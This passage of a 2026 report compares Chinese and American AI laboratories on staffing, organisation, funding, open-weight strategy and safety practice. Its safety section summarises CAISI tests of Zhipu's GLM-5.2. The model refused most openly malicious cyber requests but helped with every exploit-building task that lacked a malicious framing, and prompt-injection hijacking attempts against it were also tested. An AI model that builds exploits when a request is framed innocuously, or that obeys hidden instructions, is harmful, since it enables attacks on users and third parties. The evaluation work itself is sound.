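| OpenAI | About 4,500 | March 2026 | Whole company |
| Anthropic | About 2,500 | Early 2026 | Whole company |
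| Google DeepMind | About 6,000 | 2025 | The division, including product engineers |

Zhipu's and MiniMax's figures are the most reliable, since they come from prospectuses. The figure for Seed comes from *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. The other company totals come from press reports and are probably too low by now. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Alibaba doesn't publish a headcount for its Qwen team.

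### DeepSeek and its founder

Liang Wenfeng, who founded and controls DeepSeek, described how the company worked in two interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, in 2023 and 2024. He said researchers mostly chose their own problems and persuaded colleagues to join them. They could use the company's chips without approval, and there were no performance targets. When an idea looked promising, management gave it more people and chips.

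Liang's example was multi-head latent attention, a way of compressing a model's record of earlier text so that it takes up much less memory. It began as one young researcher's personal interest. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent several months getting the idea to work, and later used it in V3.

Liang, DeepSeek's founder, preferred to hire new graduates and people with a year or two of experience, and said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had returned from overseas. His control of the company protected researchers from commercial pressure, since DeepSeek didn't yet have outside investors asking for revenue.

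It isn't clear how much of this survives. In June 2026 DeepSeek announced that it would at least double the staff of every department, and advertised 33 kinds of job, including building data centres in Inner Mongolia. In September the head of its agent software team advertised about 150 more openings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026) reports that the September jobs were all in engineering rather than research and asked for two to ten years' experience. DeepSeek is therefore adding a more conventional engineering organisation to its group of young researchers. Letting anyone use the chips without approval is also harder with twice the staff and more customers.

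DeepSeek's author lists give some idea of staff turnover because the company marks the names of people who have left. Its best-known former researcher is probably Luo Fuli, who worked on V2 and went on to lead Xiaomi's MiMo models.

### ByteDance Seed and Alibaba's Qwen

Before 2023, ByteDance's AI laboratory had about 100 people working on language, but only about ten studied large language models. The rest mostly worked on translation and improvements to existing products. ByteDance then set up Seed to build models and a separate department, Flow, to build applications such as the Doubao chatbot. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, met many of the researchers the company wanted to recruit, including some who hadn't finished their doctorates.

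In early 2025 the company hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice-president at Google DeepMind, to run Seed's basic research. Wu spoke to more than 100 core researchers individually and found that many were excellent but that their groups worked together poorly. Wu divided the work into three levels. Edge covers long-term exploration, Focus develops the next generation of models, and Base trains and delivers the current one. Groups also began sharing more data and code. Some that used to meet every three months now report monthly, and some core teams talk every two weeks.

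雷峰网 describes how a junior researcher at Seed won support for a very expensive experiment, but needed senior managers to approve the chips. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, who was 29, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought 100 billion was safer, because a failed run would be expensive. Wu and the head of visual research supported the larger model at a formal review. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and it became one of the best video generators available.

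Training of ByteDance's main language model, Doubao 2.0, became unstable as the company scaled it up, and several teams spent about three months changing the design and data before training could continue. Gu Quanquan, who left the company in June 2026, said in an interview that the team had discussed and tested some technical plans for months, only to choose the original proposal.

In August, Seed combined the groups that prepared training data for text, code, images and speech. It also moved some of its reinforcement-learning researchers into one department and split post-training between work tools and consumer chat, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). That month ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that leading language models from abroad had pulled further ahead of ByteDance's,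 DoNews reported.

ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, took direct charge of Seed on 8 December. Wu and at least eight other senior people now report to him, and he also announced that the company's apps would share more of their engineering and algorithms. The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division* describes ByteDance as trying to catch up with Moonshot and DeepSeek. *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* (Lucia, 2026) reports that Doubao 2.2, expected in August, still hadn't appeared by 7 December.

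Alibaba had made a similar change in June, after a much more disruptive year. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader, left in March along with the heads of several areas, including post-training and programming. According to a DoNews commentary, the team lost nearly half its core members. Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, ran Qwen temporarily while the company reorganised its AI work in March, April and June. The June change put the model teams under Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, and made Zhou chief scientist. One interpretation, in another DoNews column, is that Zhou was promoted in title but lost much of his power.

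Liu Dayiheng, who had led pre-training, became head of the Qwen language models in September. The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* reports that the appointment clarified the team's leadership. Rumours of departures continued, and in November Alibaba denied that its head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left and said it would sue the publisher responsible, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

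Alibaba still released Qwen3.8-Max in August and Qwen4-Max in November, which suggests that Qwen has enough trained people, and enough of its methods written into software, to survive losing its best-known leader. The releases can't show how good the models would have been if Lin's group had stayed.

In July 2026, Tencent also merged its departments for language and multimodal models and put them under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as 吴怼怼 (2026) reported in *AI人事变阵*. Gul is right that many Chinese companies build models, but the largest have each been putting their own competing teams under one person. This is attractive for training a large model because, although teams can test small ideas separately, a final run needs one design, one set of data and thousands of chips at once.

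### Moonshot, Zhipu and the student researchers

Moonshot and Zhipu both have close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied there, and Zhipu grew out of one of its research groups. Zhipu is larger, partly because it has long built customised systems for companies and governments. About three-quarters of its employees worked in research and development when it filed its prospectus.

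The best recent descriptions of how such companies work come from a group of foreign writers and researchers who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in April and May 2026. Kevin Xu writes in Interconnected's *ChinAI mood April 26 May 4 2026* (2026) that many core researchers are doctoral students in their mid-twenties. Companies call them interns, but they stay for a year or two and have the same access to data and chips as full-time employees. Most have studied only at Chinese universities.

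Universities and companies both benefit when students work at the companies. Universities have too few chips for ambitious experiments, while companies want people who can learn new methods quickly and don't think long experience in older fields of AI helps much. Students can also publish the results with their universities. Moonshot and Tsinghua, for example, wrote a joint paper on a method of processing prompts.

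Nathan Lambert, who was on the same trip, thinks students are also more willing to do unglamorous work. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, Lambert argues that many small improvements have to fit together in a finished model, so some clever ideas must be left out. Researchers competing for personal fame may resist having their ideas dropped. Lambert mentions rumours that such conflicts brought down the organisation behind Meta's Llama models, and thinks Chinese laboratories suffer less from these conflicts.

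These accounts have limits. Another visitor, writing in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, warned that the laboratories were trying their best to make a good impression. A reader who said they worked at one of the companies told Lambert that rivalry between Chinese laboratories was real, but that people may have hidden it from a visitor. The events at ByteDance and Alibaba show that Chinese companies also have plenty of internal conflict.

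Xu also asked how the laboratories divide their chips. Some use 60 per cent for research and 20 per cent each for pre-training and post-training. Others use about half for research. Xu didn't name the companies, so neither split can be attributed to Moonshot or Zhipu, but the first is consistent with company accounts. Its 20 per cent for pre-training is between the shares that Denain and Wu found for final training runs at Zhipu and MiniMax.

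Xu sees this as a sensible response to scarcity, since a failed large run hurts a small company more. But in 2024 OpenAI gave an even larger share of its research compute to work other than final runs, so the practice isn't distinctively Chinese.

A chip shortage also takes up people's time. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, 2026) lists the hours engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips among the main burdens of the export controls. Zhipu mentions in its job advertisements that it trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, according to *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (Epoch AI, 2026). It may want more engineers who can do the same, though an American competitor could assign such engineers to other work.

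### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is the American laboratory most like Seed and Qwen. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, after the two had worked separately on similar models for years. In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into the division. The 2023 merger concentrated Google's model research about three years before ByteDance and Alibaba put theirs under their chief executives.

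OpenAI and Anthropic began as independent research organisations and have grown into large companies. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's board. In 2025, OpenAI appointed a separate chief executive for applications so that Sam Altman could spend more time on research, computing and safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Its founders created a trust, whose members have no financial stake, to choose some of the directors. None of the large American laboratories closely resembles DeepSeek in 2024, when a founder with money from another business let a small group do research without much concern for products.

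The American companies depend less on students. Lambert points out that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer ordinary internships, and that students at Google worry about being kept from important work. OpenAI has a residency for people entering the field, and Anthropic runs a fellowship in safety research, but students aren't a large part of the team that builds the main model at either company.

People change jobs often in both countries. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that 80 per cent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. No similar figures exist for Chinese laboratories. Researchers in Beijing told Lambert that moving between companies was normal there too, and that many people went wherever the mood was best.

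Researchers in both countries use AI heavily in their work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Claude wrote about 90 per cent of the code on many of the company's teams. Nearly all the Chinese developers Lambert met used Claude, though Anthropic doesn't sell it in China. Some also used tools from Moonshot and Zhipu.

The American companies have an important advantage because their researchers can use new models before the public can. Chinese researchers have to wait for the release and then get round Anthropic's restrictions, or use weaker models of their own. The advantage will grow if AI systems do more of the research and companies keep their best models private for longer.

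### Where the researchers come from and where they stay

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied DeepSeek's staff in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025). They collected the names on five DeepSeek papers and used publication records to trace where these researchers had studied and worked. Of the 201 people for whom they found career information, 111 (55 per cent) had never studied or worked outside China, and 49 (about a quarter) had spent time at an American institution. Most of those 49 had returned to China.

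The study is good evidence that a Chinese company can reach the frontier with people trained mostly at home. However, DeepSeek deliberately hired young local graduates, so it may not be typical. An author list also gives equal weight to someone who designed the model and someone who contributed a small part.

For *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were already working at American institutions in 2019. It chose them from researchers with papers at a major AI conference. Eighty-seven were still in the United States in 2025.

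However, the number of AI researchers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Carnegie's sample doesn't capture this decline because everyone in it was already in America by 2019. A student who might have gone to California ten years ago may now join Moonshot during a doctorate and never appear in either country's migration figures.

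Some senior people have gone back to China. Wu had worked at Google for almost 17 years before joining ByteDance, and Tencent hired Yao from OpenAI. But Lu Jiang, another Google researcher, joined ByteDance in 2024 and left for Apple the next year. A few famous cases don't prove that many researchers are returning, but one experienced person can bring knowledge of how an American laboratory organises a training run, which its papers rarely explain.

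Pay and access to chips, which Dan Wang lists in Freedom Frequency among America's attractions, differ greatly between the two countries. Seed offers some new doctoral graduates salaries of a million yuan (about $140,000) or more, as well as its own share scheme. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. The first figure is a salary for beginners and the second an average for all staff, but this can't explain most of the gap. When Xu's group told Chinese researchers roughly how many chips OpenAI had for each researcher, "their jaws literally dropped".

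The Chinese government has also made it riskier for companies to move abroad. *Mandate of AI*, by afraw, describes how the government blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore. The *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. In 2025, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. There is no public count of AI researchers who face travel limits. Such limits may keep some people in China, but they also give Chinese researchers in America a reason not to go back.

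### Safety work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and describe the precautions they will take if a model gets close to having them. They also publish safety test results with most major models. Chinese companies have made more general promises. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. Zhipu had also promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, but hadn't done so by the end of 2025. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

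Companies can change the promises in their published frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. The frameworks still let outsiders compare what a company does with what it said it would do.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter controls on AI, graded companies' safety practices in December 2025. It gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek and Zhipu a D. Companies score higher for disclosing what they do, so one that did good work privately would score badly. No company in either country got better than a D for its preparations to control superhuman AI.

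CAISI's July tests of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 give more direct evidence, although they cover only one Chinese model in detail. Zhipu had published no results on the model's safeguards. CAISI first sent the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyber attacks, and it refused most of them. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building a working exploit over as many as 300 messages, without an openly malicious explanation, and it never refused. The model also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models.

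GLM-5.2 did better in tests of hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. An automated search for new attacks needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack the closed American ones.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their companies add to the public service, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, without any filters Zhipu might use. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what customers of Zhipu's own service would experience, but a better guide to the risk of misuse, since anyone who downloads the weights can avoid the company's filters and train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing before release is more important when a company publishes the weights, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

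Companies must test a chatbot and register it with the government before offering it to the Chinese public. Much of the testing concerns political and other prohibited content, so passing reveals little about whether a model can help with an exploit. In August, ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the department's name alone doesn't show how much of its work concerns dangerous abilities.

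Team sizes are even harder to compare. Google DeepMind's researchers put the group working on the safety of advanced AI at about 30 to 50 people in 2024, but the Chinese companies haven't published equivalent counts. Promises of resources aren't reliable evidence either. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

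The young Chinese researchers Xu met agreed that AI should be safe, but generally thought the government should work out how. Several defined AGI as the moment when AI could replace them, and seemed more curious than worried. Xu thinks this is partly because people in China have few ways to influence policy and so see little point in debating it. The employee who replied to Lambert was more critical, arguing that an engineering mindset and internal power often crowd out broader questions about society and morality.

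The evidence from research papers seems very different. Stanford's AI Index counted 322 Chinese papers on responsible AI and 788 American ones at selected conferences in 2024. In 2025 it counted 812 Chinese papers and 394 American ones. CIW takes this as a sign that Chinese institutions are moving towards such research, though the American total for 2019 to 2025 is still larger.

The size of the change is a reason for caution. The two countries' combined total rose by only 9 per cent, from 1,110 to 1,206, while the American count fell by exactly half. American researchers are unlikely to have lost interest that quickly. A change in how Stanford identified papers or which conferences it covered could explain some of the fall.

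Even an accurate count would be weak evidence about the companies. "Responsible AI" includes bias, privacy and explaining a model's decisions as well as the risk of losing control of the model. University researchers write many of the papers, and their work may never affect how DeepSeek or ByteDance releases a model. American laboratories also publish important safety research on their own websites, which a count of conference papers leaves out. The figures do show that China has many people whom its laboratories could hire to do safety work.

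### Whether organisation explains the results

ByteDance has about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, and roughly 350 B300-equivalents for each of the 1,000 people at Seed. DeepSeek has between 90 and 175 per person, if it now employs 200 to 400 people. Yet ByteDance's chief executive says the company has fallen further behind in language models, so compute isn't the only thing that determines which Chinese company does best.

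Organisation is a plausible reason. DeepSeek's researchers could start experiments without a long approval process, while ByteDance's had trouble coordinating their teams. But the companies differ in other ways. ByteDance uses many of its chips to serve customers, and Seed works on video, robotics and biology as well as language. Zhu Wenjia, who leads its post-training for chat, says that it also refuses to distil competitors' models, because the quick gains would hide weaknesses in its own pre-training. Any of these differences could delay it by several months.

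Similarly, in America, Google has more AI chips than OpenAI or Anthropic, but both companies' models scored higher than Google's on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index. Companies within each country differ so much that it is hard to argue that a particular national way of working is best.

A rough calculation can show how much there is left for organisation to explain between the countries. Suppose that American developers' compute grows three to four times a year, and that better methods make each unit of it 2.5 to 3 times as effective. Their effective compute then grows between 7.5 and 12 times a year. A Chinese company with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would match an American company from

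ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years, or ln 10 / ln 7.5 ≈ 1.14 years

earlier, which is 11 to 14 months. CAISI measured lags of six and eight months, so Chinese models seem to be three to eight months better than their developers' compute would predict. On private tests, where the lag is eight to ten months, the difference falls to between one and six.

The growth rates are assumptions, and the calculation assumes that companies use all compute for the same purposes. It also gives no particular reason to attribute the remaining months to organisation. Distillation could account for some of them, as could American research that Chinese companies can read, test cheaply and improve. Lambert's argument that students and modest teams are good at combining many known improvements fits this evidence, but it would apply mainly to following other laboratories' work. It doesn't show that the same teams would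 do as well if they had to choose the direction themselves.

ByteDance's reorganisation may provide a better test, because it changed who runs Seed much faster than it could change Seed's chips or researchers. If Doubao starts catching up with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models during 2027, better management would be a strong candidate explanation. The result will be harder to interpret if the new limits on renting chips abroad hurt some of the three companies more than others.

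## Where the money comes from, and why Chinese laboratories give models away

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending to total $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up the companies' October forecasts, which were at least $80 billion higher than in January. The $650 billion figure in Kyle Chan's April testimony to Congress, published by Brookings, is therefore out of date.

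Chinese spending is much smaller but has also grown quickly. The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, except for Alibaba's three-year plan, for which it uses Chan's dollar figure.

| Company | Kind of funding | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Capital spending | $720–740 billion | Forecast for 2026 |
| ByteDance | Capital spending | Up to $70 billion | Under discussion for 2026 |
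| ByteDance | Bank loan | $29.6 billion | September 2026 |
| Tencent | Capital spending | 166 billion yuan ($25 billion) | January–September 2026 |
| Alibaba | Capital spending | 118 billion yuan ($18 billion) | April–September 2026 |
| Alibaba | Planned spending on AI and cloud | Over 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) | Three years |
| Alibaba | Sale of new shares | HK$80 billion ($10 billion) | August 2026 |
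| Anthropic | US stock-market listing | $81 billion | November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Private round | Over $7 billion | June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Private round | About 105.5 billion yuan ($16 billion), reported | November 2026 |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong listing | About $560 million | January 2026 |
| Zhipu | Shares and convertible bonds | $5 billion, launched | By September 2026 |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong listing | $619 million | January 2026 |

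Alibaba and Tencent publish accounts, so their spending figures are reliable. ByteDance is private, and the $70 billion figure for it comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. That would be more than twice what it spent in 2025, and the total could reach $100 billion in 2027, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that the company had already raised its 2026 budget by at least a quarter in May and given Chinese chips a larger share of it. ByteDance may still struggle to find enough chips to spend the money on.

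The fairest comparison is for a single quarter. From July to September, the four American companies spent over $210 billion, while Tencent and Alibaba together spent about $20 billion. If ByteDance spent a quarter of its $70 billion in those months, the three Chinese companies spent about $37 billion, and the American companies spent between five and six times as much.

That ratio may overstate China's relative spending, because Tencent had an unusual quarter. Its capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier, but over the first nine months it grew less than threefold, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

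OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear among the big spenders because they rent most of their computing power. Adding their rent to Microsoft's or Amazon's capital spending would count some data centres twice.

### What pays for Chinese models

Most of the money behind the largest Chinese laboratories comes from older businesses. ByteDance made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue grew by about 30 per cent, but profit fell slightly. Profit fell from 26 per cent of revenue in 2023 to 16.7 per cent in the first half of 2026, a decline that 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) attributes mainly to AI spending.

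Banks don't seem worried. ByteDance asked for $20 billion and received offers of more than $30 billion (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). It will pay 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar interest rate, down from 0.85 on its previous foreign loan.

Tencent pays for AI mostly with income from games, advertising and financial services. Its new AI products reduced operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in the third quarter. The most successful of them, an office assistant called WorkBuddy, has more than 10 million daily users and was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year in November. Tencent also prepaid suppliers about 86 billion yuan for computing power. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculated this from Tencent's free cash flow (the cash left after investment), which was minus 69.1 billion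 yuan but would have been plus 16.9 billion without the prepayments.

Alibaba reports the income and losses of its AI laboratory and applications separately from those of its cloud business, which makes it the best illustration of how a Chinese company pays for models. These are its results for July to September, from 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*:

| Alibaba division | Revenue | Growth over a year | Adjusted operating profit |
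|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud and computing | 61.0 billion yuan | 53% | 8.8 billion yuan |
| AI laboratory and applications | 4.4 billion yuan | 51% | −10.5 billion yuan |

The cloud division's profit nearly covered the laboratory's loss. However, some of the division's growth came from renting computing power to the laboratory, so Alibaba was partly paying itself. Sales to outside customers, which are better evidence that the business works, grew by 64 per cent.

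Alibaba as a whole still spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it brought in that quarter. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects investment to peak between the start of 2027 and the middle of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive after that, as more of the chips Alibaba designs become available. Wu also said that the new American chip rule might force the company to lower its long-term targets for computing power and investment. The reason for that cut would be a shortage of chips, although Alibaba also has less spare cash than before.

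DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no such parent and depend on investors. DeepSeek took its first outside money in June. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the round himself, and the main outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

October reports put DeepSeek's second round at no less than $12 billion, and later reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed a figure, but the later one is plausible. Company registration records show that the new investors' joint vehicle owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* values the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion), which would make that stake worth about 106 billion yuan.

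The American independents can raise much more. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November was the largest on record, raising about $81 billion and leaving the company worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day, according to the Associated Press. DeepSeek is valued at about a twentieth of that.

### Why the gap in private investment is misleading

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The ratio is a reasonable guide to how much more easily American start-ups raised money, but a poor measure of what the two countries spend on AI.

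The figure covers only money that investors put into private companies. It excludes the advertising profits that ByteDance spends on chips. It also excludes similar spending by Google and Meta, but the omission matters more for China because a larger share of its spending comes from inside big companies.

The USCC quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the four big American companies spent at least $350 billion on capital investment in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Adding these amounts to Stanford's figures lowers the ratio of American to Chinese spending to about 12 to 1. However, the Chinese companies listed with that estimate don't include ByteDance. Using Bank of America's higher estimate of $98 billion for Chinese capital spending lowers the ratio to about 6 to 1. Neither ratio is exact, because some of the money investors gave American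 start-ups went towards the cloud companies' data centres and is counted twice.

Stanford's figure also leaves out China's guidance funds, through which the government invests public money alongside private investors in industries it chooses. The new national fund is worth $138 billion, according to Brookings. Only part of that will go to AI, with robotics as one of the main targets, and funds like this invest over many years, so adding the whole amount to one year's total would be wrong.

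Private and state money aren't clearly separate either. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, provided about 7.7 per cent of DeepSeek's second funding round, or roughly 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) if the reported total is right. China Telecom, also state-owned, invested in the round as well.

The ratio is also likely to change in the 2026 figures. DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion, almost twice what Stanford counted for all of China in 2025. American companies have raised more too, so the gap in private investment hasn't necessarily closed.

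### How closed and open companies earn money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell subscriptions and charge other businesses for each token. No outside host can offer their models for less, so they can charge more than a model costs to run and put the difference towards research. The USCC adds that much of their advantage lies in data and training methods, which they protect as trade secrets.

A company that publishes its model's weights has to compete with outside hosts that sell access to the same model. Among the hosts tracked by a public comparison site, Bresnick counted at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, that offer DeepSeek's latest model. DeepSeek's licence allows free commercial use, so these hosts owe it nothing.

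Chinese companies have several reasons to accept this:

- **Reputation.** Few people outside China had heard of Moonshot or MiniMax before they released popular open models. A well-known model helps a start-up recruit researchers, raise money and find customers.
- **Trust.** A foreign bank may not want to send its data to a company in Beijing. If it can download the weights, it can run the model on its own machines.
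- **Chips.** Foreign hosts supply the hardware, so the model can spread without using the developer's own scarce chips.
- **Sales of something else.** Alibaba can earn money from renting out servers even if the model that runs on them is free.

Chinese companies also lose less domestic revenue by releasing a model openly than OpenAI would in America, because Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software. The government has responded by subsidising access to models, and some provinces have offered to cut data centres' electricity bills by up to half.

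Meta once followed a similar strategy in the United States, publishing the weights of its Llama models and earning its money from advertising. Its new flagship, Muse Wonder Full, is closed. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia also release some open models, but these are generally weaker than the best closed ones. In October the start-up Reflection, which Nvidia has invested in, introduced an open model to compete with Chinese ones (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

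### Adoption and price

By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. In the month to 8 December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded large models there were Chinese, and developers uploaded nearly twice as many modified versions of Chinese models as of American ones.

Downloads show that Chinese models are popular with people who build on open weights, but they reveal little about the most capable models. The most downloaded model that month was a small ByteDance program that writes captions for videos, based on an older version of Qwen. A single company can also download a model many times. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini never download a model, so the comparison leaves out the main American products.

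Chan told Congress that American companies have been "far more commercially successful" in earning money directly from their models. Chinese models can still have a great many users, since people can use a free model without paying its developer.

Low prices have helped Chinese models spread, even among customers who don't run the weights themselves. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, but K2.5 cost a quarter as much. Artificial Analysis averaged the prices of three input tokens and one output token:

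- **Kimi K2.5:** (3 × $0.60 + $3) / 4 = $1.20 per million tokens
- **GPT-5.2:** (3 × $1.75 + $14) / 4 ≈ $4.81 per million tokens

Six months later, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens, five times as much as K2.5 and slightly more than GPT-5.2. K3 is a much larger and better model than K2.5, but customers can no longer assume that a leading Chinese model will be cheap. DeepSeek's models are still cheap, and foreign hosts would compete to run them even if DeepSeek raised its own prices.

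### The models that aren't free

Some of the best Chinese models were never open. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, although it publishes smaller ones such as the captioning program. It can do without the publicity, since it already has one of the most popular AI apps in China and can promote new products to the users of its other apps.

Alibaba has published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max but withheld those of Qwen4-Max. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in October that open source was Europe's best chance in AI. Withholding Qwen4-Max is compatible with that position if Alibaba wants smaller open models to attract developers and a closed flagship to bring in revenue.

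Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are a compromise. Anyone can download the weights, but a company that serves the model and has annual sales of more than $20 million must negotiate terms with Moonshot, as Bresnick describes. This requirement covers the large hosts that might take Moonshot's customers, while small businesses and researchers can use K3 much as they would any open model.

Laboratories can also make money by delaying the release of a model's weights. Zhipu offered GLM-5.4 to paying subscribers first and promised to release the weights later. Even a few weeks' delay is valuable when a new model may lead for only a month or two.

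### The argument in *Two Loops*

The USCC's paper *Two Loops*, published in March 2026, makes the most ambitious case for the Chinese approach. It argues that open models could give China an advantage that the United States can't remove by controlling chips. The argument has four steps:

1. Open weights and low prices bring in developers, who adapt the models and share their improvements. Chinese laboratories learn from these and release better models, which bring in more developers. This is the first loop.
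2. Factories, logistics companies and robot makers put the models to work and collect data that nobody could find on the internet. They use the data to improve the models, which can then do more jobs and collect more data. This is the second loop.
3. Much of this work needs only small models. The paper cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that these cost 10 to 30 times less to run than frontier models.
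4. American controls mainly limit the chips for training very large models, so they do little to slow the second loop.

Good evidence supports parts of the first loop. The number of open Chinese models in Epoch AI's database grew from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the American number grew from 213 to 622. Chinese laboratories also reuse each other's work, as Zhipu did with DeepSeek's sparse attention. But Zhipu relied on a published design, which it could have used just as well if nobody outside China had downloaded the model. Foreign users who run the weights on their own servers don't automatically send anything back to the developer.

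There is less evidence for the second loop. One of the paper's examples is a factory in Guangdong that uses cameras and AI to check quality, which reduced its equipment repair rate by 20 per cent and saves it more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year. But the paper doesn't show that the factory's data improved any general model. The factory owns the data and may have no reason to share it with Alibaba or DeepSeek. Pictures of faulty parts are also unlikely to teach a model to write software or do mathematics.

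*Two Loops* acknowledges some of these difficulties. Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data, and in 2025 Tang Jie, one of Zhipu's founders, described the country's good data as "fragmented and scattered". The government has set up a national register of public data and allowed companies to count data as an asset in their accounts, which may encourage more sharing.

Even if both loops work as described, they wouldn't necessarily help China match the best general models, though they would help it use AI widely and build better robots. The paper says that China could lead without matching those models. It also quoted a forecast that Chinese capital spending would stay flat in 2026, but the large increases at Tencent and Alibaba suggest that the biggest Chinese companies don't see wide adoption as a substitute for more computing power.

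### Whether free models can pay for frontier training

One commercial objection to giving models away is that other companies can then undercut the developer. A host that didn't develop the model has no research costs to recover, so it can sell access for little more than the cost of its chips. The developer has to match that price or lose customers, and either way it earns too little to train the next model. The problem gets worse as training becomes more expensive.

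The early accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax support this. Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($44 million) in 2024, and MiniMax about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to their prospectuses. Neither company's revenue came close to what Denain and Wu estimated it spent on computing power for research and development.

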